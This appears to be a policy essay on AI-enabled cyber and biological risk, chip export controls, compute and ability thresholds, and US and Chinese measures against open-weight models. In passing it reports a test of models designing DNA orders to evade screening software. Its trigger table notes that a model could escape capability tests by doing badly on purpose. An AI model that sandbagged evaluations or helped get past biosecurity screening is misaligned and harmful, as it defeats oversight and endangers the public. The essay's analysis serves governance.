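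Companies can do some of this checking before they contact a maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a project in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Models can also write patches, but maintainers can't accept them without checking. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses a study in which about half of the AI-written patches failed. An attacker whose code fails can usually try again, but a defender who installs a faulty patch may break a working system or wrongly believe it is safe.

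### The race after a flaw becomes public

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now quickly turn such public clues into working attacks. If so, keeping the full details secret protects users less than it used to.

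Suppose that every 30 days, half of the users who still need a security update install it. An attacker who takes 30 days to exploit the flaw it fixes will find half of the users still exposed, while one who takes a day will find 98% exposed. Faster attacks can therefore reach more users even if defenders write patches as quickly as before.

### Why the balance differs between targets

Whether defenders can keep up depends on how fast they can repair a weakness, how much damage one failure does, and whether the attacker needs more than one success. The table gives rough judgments for four targets.

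| Target | Speed of repair | Damage from one success | Is one success enough for a disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser with automatic updates | Days to weeks | Usually limited to the people attacked | Rarely |
| A widely used open-source library | Weeks to months, and longer in products that include it | Possibly many companies | Sometimes |
| Controllers in a power grid | Months, if the operator must wait for a shutdown | A regional blackout | Yes, for that region |
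| A population without immunity to a virus | About a year for a vaccine, longer to distribute it | Possibly a pandemic | Yes, if the virus spreads easily |

Defenders have the best chance with web browsers, where one company finds the flaws, writes the fixes and sends them to nearly everyone. They have the worst chance against a new virus, because nobody can update people's immune systems overnight. Some biological defences are easier to improve, such as the software that screens DNA orders. Reflection AI tested how well models could design orders to get past this software, without ordering any DNA, and Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46%. Screening companies could update their software once they learn about the weakness.

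An attacker often needs only one way in, so a defender has to close them all. Suppose a company has 50 security flaws and fixes 45 of them. If an attacker has a 30% chance of finding and exploiting each remaining flaw, the chance of at least one success is still about 83%. Fixing 49 lowers it to 30%. Finding thousands of flaws may therefore protect people very little until defenders have fixed almost all the ones that matter.

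Once inside a network, an attacker may be detected at any step. An attack with 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated corporate network, would have only about a 19% chance of going unnoticed if each step had a 95% chance. Good monitoring can therefore protect a network with unpatched flaws if somebody responds to the alarm in time. Biological attackers also have to complete several difficult steps, but once a contagious virus is spreading, they don't have to do anything more.

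For software, the balance may change over time. Anthropic expects developers eventually to use models like Mythos Preview to catch flaws before release, which would leave attackers with fewer to find. It sees danger in the period before then, when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. The Glasswing figures support delaying the release of a model with major new hacking abilities, especially if maintainers get help during the delay, but not withholding it indefinitely, since defenders outside the programme need such models too.

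### Inferring safety from a quiet record

People have been able to download capable models for years, and no known AI-enabled attack has killed thousands of people. This is evidence against predictions that wide access would quickly and regularly cause catastrophes, but much weaker evidence against predictions of rare ones. If catastrophes happened independently at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of going three years without one. Going ten years without one would be just as likely at a rate of 0.3 a year, and that rate means about a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year.

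The record for current models is far shorter. By early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 at attacking networks, had been available for about a month. If it were going to cause one catastrophe a year on average, there would still be a 92% chance of none in its first month. Attackers also need time to learn what a model can do and to prepare. We can infer little about this model from earlier years with weaker ones.

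Smaller events happen often enough to count. DNA companies could record suspicious orders, and power companies could share details of attempted break-ins, including any signs that a model had helped. A rise in failed attempts would be a warning even if nobody had died. A fall in the number of attempts that hosting companies detect would be harder to interpret, since attackers might have given up or started running their own copies of a model.

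## What governments can enforce

Anthropic could delay the wide release of Mythos Preview because it held the weights. A government that wants every developer to delay in the same way has to enforce this against companies that would rather release their models, including some in countries where it has no law enforcement authority.

People disagree about whether governments can enforce limits on who uses powerful models. Some think they can do so by regulating hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and even running the largest ones takes several servers. Officials can count chips and inspect the companies that own them. Others expect only law-abiding users to comply. An American bank will drop a forbidden model as soon as its lawyers object, but someone planning to attack the power grid will keep his copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and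 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work after that, though "only at the right chokepoints".

### Why chips are easier to control than files

Kimi K3, compressed to 4 bits per weight, fits on a pocket-sized drive, and copying it leaves the original intact. AI chips, unlike model weights, are physical objects that can only be in one place at a time. A few companies design the best ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of them. The chips need a lot of electricity, and they become outdated within a few years, so their owners have to keep buying from the same suppliers.

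Larger projects are easier for officials to find. A developer would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8 × 10^24 operations, would need about 1,900 chips and less than 3 megawatts over the same period, so it would not stand out in an ordinary data centre. Running one copy of the finished Kimi K3 model takes about 24 chips.

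### The remote-access rule of November 19

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its limits on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200. It replaced a presumption that it would refuse export licences with case-by-case decisions, on conditions that included testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. On May 31, BIS confirmed that sellers also need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiaries in other countries, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains.

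Chinese developers could still rent chips in countries such as Malaysia. BIS had long advised that using software remotely is not an export, which made renting hard to restrict directly. The rule that took effect on November 19 instead restricts the supply of chips to the data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies when someone later passes the chips on or uses them to serve such companies, and when the chips are already inside a foreign-made server.

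"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s across all of a data centre's Chinese customers. At the speed assumed above, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, but about seven months to repeat Kimi K2.5's run. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which might keep some of them below the limit.

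Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". American inspectors can't switch off servers in Malaysia, but a data centre owner there will probably want the next generation of Nvidia chips, which those restrictions could block. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in America.

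BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This could affect enforcement, because BIS has to decide what counts as a linked data centre and how much a supplier must find out about its customers' customers.

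The last question is likely to come up often. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The November rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so using an intermediary doesn't remove the need for a licence. But the supplier has to know who the real customer is, and an intermediary that wants to keep the business has a reason to hide it.

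### Smuggling

Smugglers avoid the limits on renting by taking the chips into China. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). A November Reuters report refers to smuggling cases that had gone unpunished (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

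This evidence shows that smuggling happens, but it doesn't provide a reliable count of smuggled chips. Even a modest number could matter, because the 1,900 H100s needed to repeat Kimi K2.5's training in 90 days would fill fewer than 240 eight-chip servers, which could arrive in many small shipments. Smuggling the 32,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations would take about 4,000 servers, and the buyer would also need power and spare parts to keep them running. Smuggling therefore helps a developer that is catching up more than one that wants to lead. Unpunished cases weaken the controls further, because smugglers who expect at worst to lose a shipment can raise their prices to cover the loss.

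### The effect on Chinese developers

The best evidence that chip controls matter comes from the companies that would lose the chips. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing (The Business Times, November 26). This is a forecast made a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot may keep some access through licences or smaller data centres.

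Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it was already late. One source said that American developers' safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. Owners of data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, which could reflect lost Chinese demand, although rental prices also change for other reasons.

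A longer interval between releases would increase the average capability lag. Suppose Moonshot were the only developer that mattered and each of its releases were two months behind the best closed models, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. The lag would then grow until the next release, averaging five months with releases every six months and eight months with releases once a year. Defenders would gain about three months on average, or less if another developer published a model in between.

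Chinese companies can also make up for some of the missing hardware. Three days before the Moonshot report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that developers short of chips are adapting through better algorithms. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation is another way around the controls. But the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that a developer has much more trouble when it loses both chips and a teacher model.

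One essay on Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. That would disappoint someone who wants America to win a race, but the delay could still be useful if it gave hospitals and power companies three more months to prepare.

### Compute thresholds

Governments also need a way to decide which models a rule covers. A *compute threshold* applies the rule to any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 carries systemic risk. The developer can estimate the total before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. An inspector can check the estimate against purchase records and electricity bills without knowing what the model can do.

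These thresholds have a serious weakness, because a model can advance the frontier of AI capabilities without reaching them. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a December post on X by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. He wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that people often overestimate how much computing its models need. Most of these models would fall below California's threshold, though Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained even one larger model.

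Some supporters of international limits found this alarming. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish new training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of computers large enough to use them. If a much smaller group is enough, inspectors may not be watching every group that could use the methods. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

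A third user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves open the possibility that the strongest models used more. He guessed that Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods might cut this to a third. If both guesses are right, a secret project would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, which would require tens of thousands of H100s to finish within a few months. Nesov is right to focus on the strongest models, because an inspector needs to know how much compute the dangerous abilities take.

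Kimi K2.5 is a more worrying example for the EU. By Epoch AI's estimates, it roughly matched GPT-5 but was trained with only a little over half the operations in the EU's threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold every year as methods improve, but it would then cover many more developers, most of them working on models that are no longer remarkable. With sixfold yearly progress, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall below 3 × 10^24 within two years to cover the same abilities.

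Thresholds also depend on what regulators count. A distilled model can seem to have taken little compute to train if the count leaves out the training of its teacher model. Operations also vary in size, and a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. The November chip rule adjusts for size by multiplying speed by the number of bits, but a simple count of operations does not.

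The total amount of hardware still matters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer has to run many experiments to find the methods that let a final run use little compute. That favours controls on how many chips a company can use over rules about the size of any single run.

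### Triggers based on ability

A regulator could instead apply a rule when a model shows a dangerous ability. President Trump's June order does this by having the NSA identify covered models from their results on classified cyber tests. The EU can classify a model below its compute threshold as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure between the two, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better training methods lower the loss, as more compute does, so a limit based on loss would not become outdated the way a compute threshold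 does.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of using loss for a limit but pointed out drawbacks. He explained that loss does not reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly at hacking. Officials would also have to ensure that developers measured loss on the same text, because some text is easier to predict.

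| Trigger | When officials can apply it | How a dangerous model could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | Before training | The developer uses better methods or distillation |
| Pretraining loss | After the first stage of training | The model gains the ability through reinforcement learning |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Once testers have the model | The tests are too easy, or the model does badly on purpose |
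| Total chips a developer can use | At any time | The developer uses smuggled chips or rents under another name |

Tests of ability come closest to measuring the danger, but they happen last, and officials need the developer's cooperation to run them. If a rule requires tests only before release, a company can have a dangerous model for months without having to test it. Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心. The November model was significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Someone could steal such a model before any release test. Officials could use a compute threshold as an early, crude filter to decide which projects to test, provided they can also test a smaller model when they have reason to worry about it.

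### Control points after publication

None of these triggers helps with weights that are already public. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 briefly gave the United States an export control written for model weights, but it covered only certain closed models and exempted published ones, as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the regulation of November 19 formally removed the control on weights. Even a strict version could not have required Moonshot to get an American licence before publishing a model from China.

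American officials can still put pressure on the American companies that distribute, host or use such a model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes the obstacles to enforcement. Users can get around a national block on DeepSeek's chat service with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country, although limits on app stores and payments would still deter some people. The weights are harder to block, because copies also circulate on file-sharing networks and a company can run them on computers with no internet connection. After the company has fine-tuned the model or trained another on its outputs, even an honest engineer may struggle to say whether the result is still a Chinese model.

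The size of the largest models leaves governments one useful point of control. Most people who want to run Kimi K3 have to rent servers or use a hosting company, and either supplier can ask who they are. Those 24 H100s are only about 3% of the limit in the November rule, which also doesn't apply to an American or Russian criminal. A rule that made suppliers check everyone who rented 24 chips for a weekend would cover thousands of start-ups and university laboratories. It might still deter a careless attacker, but a careful one could use a stolen identity or a supplier in a country without the rule.

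### Washington's response to Kimi K3

The US government had considered several of these measures before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List in 2025, which would have barred Americans from supplying them with controlled goods and technology without a licence. The White House considered an order requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for a breach. Officials also discussed an advisory about the developers and draft rules based on the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four proposals.

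Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived proposals to restrict Chinese models. Sources told Axios in July that the administration might not need a ban, because procurement rules, the threat of Entity List designations and public pressure could get American companies to drop the models. Within days, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, officials decided to defend open-weight models and ordinary distillation but treat secret, industrial-scale distillation, which Moonshot was accused of, as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for such cases "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

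By mid-November, US officials had still "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies, according to The Jerusalem Post. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had published an advisory that accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation and recommended defences to American companies. China's government answered the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

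In November, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure. Companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models and avoid new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea had much support. Airbnb said it runs mostly on American models and uses the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

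On November 20, after a seven-month investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. They compare the situation to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress heard a warning about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models are harder to find and remove than radios on a tower, because a company may have renamed a model and built it into another product. The committees recommend building American alternatives, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and agreeing on lasting rules with allies.

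| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a company that wants to obey | Effect on a criminal with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule for chips | In force since November 19 | Its data centres may need licences | None now; may delay a stronger model |
| Advisory on distillation | Published September 8 | It gets advice on protecting its models | None |
| Entity List designations over distillation | Threatened | It may stop dealing with the developer | None |
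| Liability for hosting | Considered in 2025 and dropped; under discussion again | It may stop hosting Chinese models | None if the criminal has enough hardware |
| Procurement limits | Discussed in July | It drops the models to keep government contracts | None |
| Public disclosure | Under consideration | It may switch models to avoid criticism | None |
| House recommendations | Published, with no legal force | It may have to list the models it runs | Little, though shared warnings could help victims |

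Adding a developer to the Entity List would probably not cut off American access to its models, although Axios reports that it effectively would. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a public file sends it nothing. Z.ai is already on the list, yet in July the chief executive of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, said the exchange was running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 alongside Kimi and had cut its AI spending nearly in half. A designation could still slow Moonshot's next model by making chips and software harder for it to buy. Full financial sanctions would go further, because Americans could no longer pay Moonshot for its hosted service.

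Liability for hosting is the proposal most likely to affect attackers who lack their own hardware. Several American companies might stop offering Kimi K3, and those that continued would have a financial reason to check their customers. Attackers could move to foreign hosts. Defenders who need an unrestricted model quickly, as Hugging Face did in July, would also have fewer hosts to choose from.

Recent break-ins in South Korea show how little the other proposals would do once an attacker has the tools. Over several days in late September and early October, someone breached several of the country's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the model was running on DeepSeek's own service, the company could have closed the account. If the attacker had a private copy, an American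 disclosure rule or procurement limit would have made no difference, and the banks would have had to rely on their own defences and the police. According to another essay on Just Security, export controls on American open models would require developers to check their users' identities but would also do little about misuse at home.

Restrictions on companies can still serve other purposes, such as protecting a company from a model's developer. If a Chinese model contained a hidden flaw, an American power company that had avoided the model would be safer. Protecting the company from everyone else who has the model is a different problem.

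### Whether publishing weights is speech

American courts could strike down some of these measures as prior restraints on speech, as Mark and Scher's analysis suggests. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that Congress should build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

The best precedent for developers is an encryption case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that researchers exchange ideas through weights too. The government could reply that people can read source code but can't understand trillions of numbers without running them on a computer, and that it wants to control what the model does. Both arguments are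 reasonable, and a court might protect a small model published with a research paper more strongly than a commercial model that can attack a power grid.

Vagle's approach would spare Congress from guessing which argument will win. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where a state board had to approve films before anyone could show them. The Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to block a film, to go to court and prove its case, with a prompt ruling from a judge. A licence for weights could work the same way. Officials might have 30 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish it unless the officials persuaded a judge that it was too dangerous. The judge would have to decide quickly, because a model can become outdated in a few months. The June directive against Anthropic had none of these protections.

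Banning Americans from downloading Chinese models would raise a different constitutional question. Moonshot can't claim First Amendment rights for what it does in Beijing, but its American users have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist literature from abroad only to people who asked for it. Congress has also barred presidents from using emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count. A rule requiring Airbnb to disclose its use of Qwen would be easier to defend, because courts often let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. The rules most likely to survive in court therefore tend to be ones that criminals can ignore. Chip controls are an exception, because they restrict hardware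 sales rather than publishing.

### China's draft controls

China's government can restrict AI technology before its companies publish it. On October 16, it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The proposal would ban companies from exporting 14 of the technologies and require them to get permission to export the other 26. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. It would also cover some advanced chip designs.

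China's draft export rules would require a company to get permission before deploying a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This resembles structured access on a national scale, since the weights would stay in China. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

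The exemption for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro reflects the fact that nobody can recall their weights. A successor would be new technology, so if it fell within the restricted list, Moonshot would have to apply before publishing it. Chinese officials would then have a chance to refuse, which American officials lack, and they could enforce a refusal because the company's staff and offices are in China. But simplified licensing might be a formality, or a way to favour companies the government likes.

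Beijing may not have settled that question. Before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese policy demands both development and security and that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. Observers had predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but Chinese developers had kept releasing open models. The draft gives officials a legal means to crack down, but the prohibited items Global Times describes concern sensitive data, government systems and chip design. A Chinese developer might therefore still get permission to publish a model whose main danger is that people can use it to hack power companies abroad.
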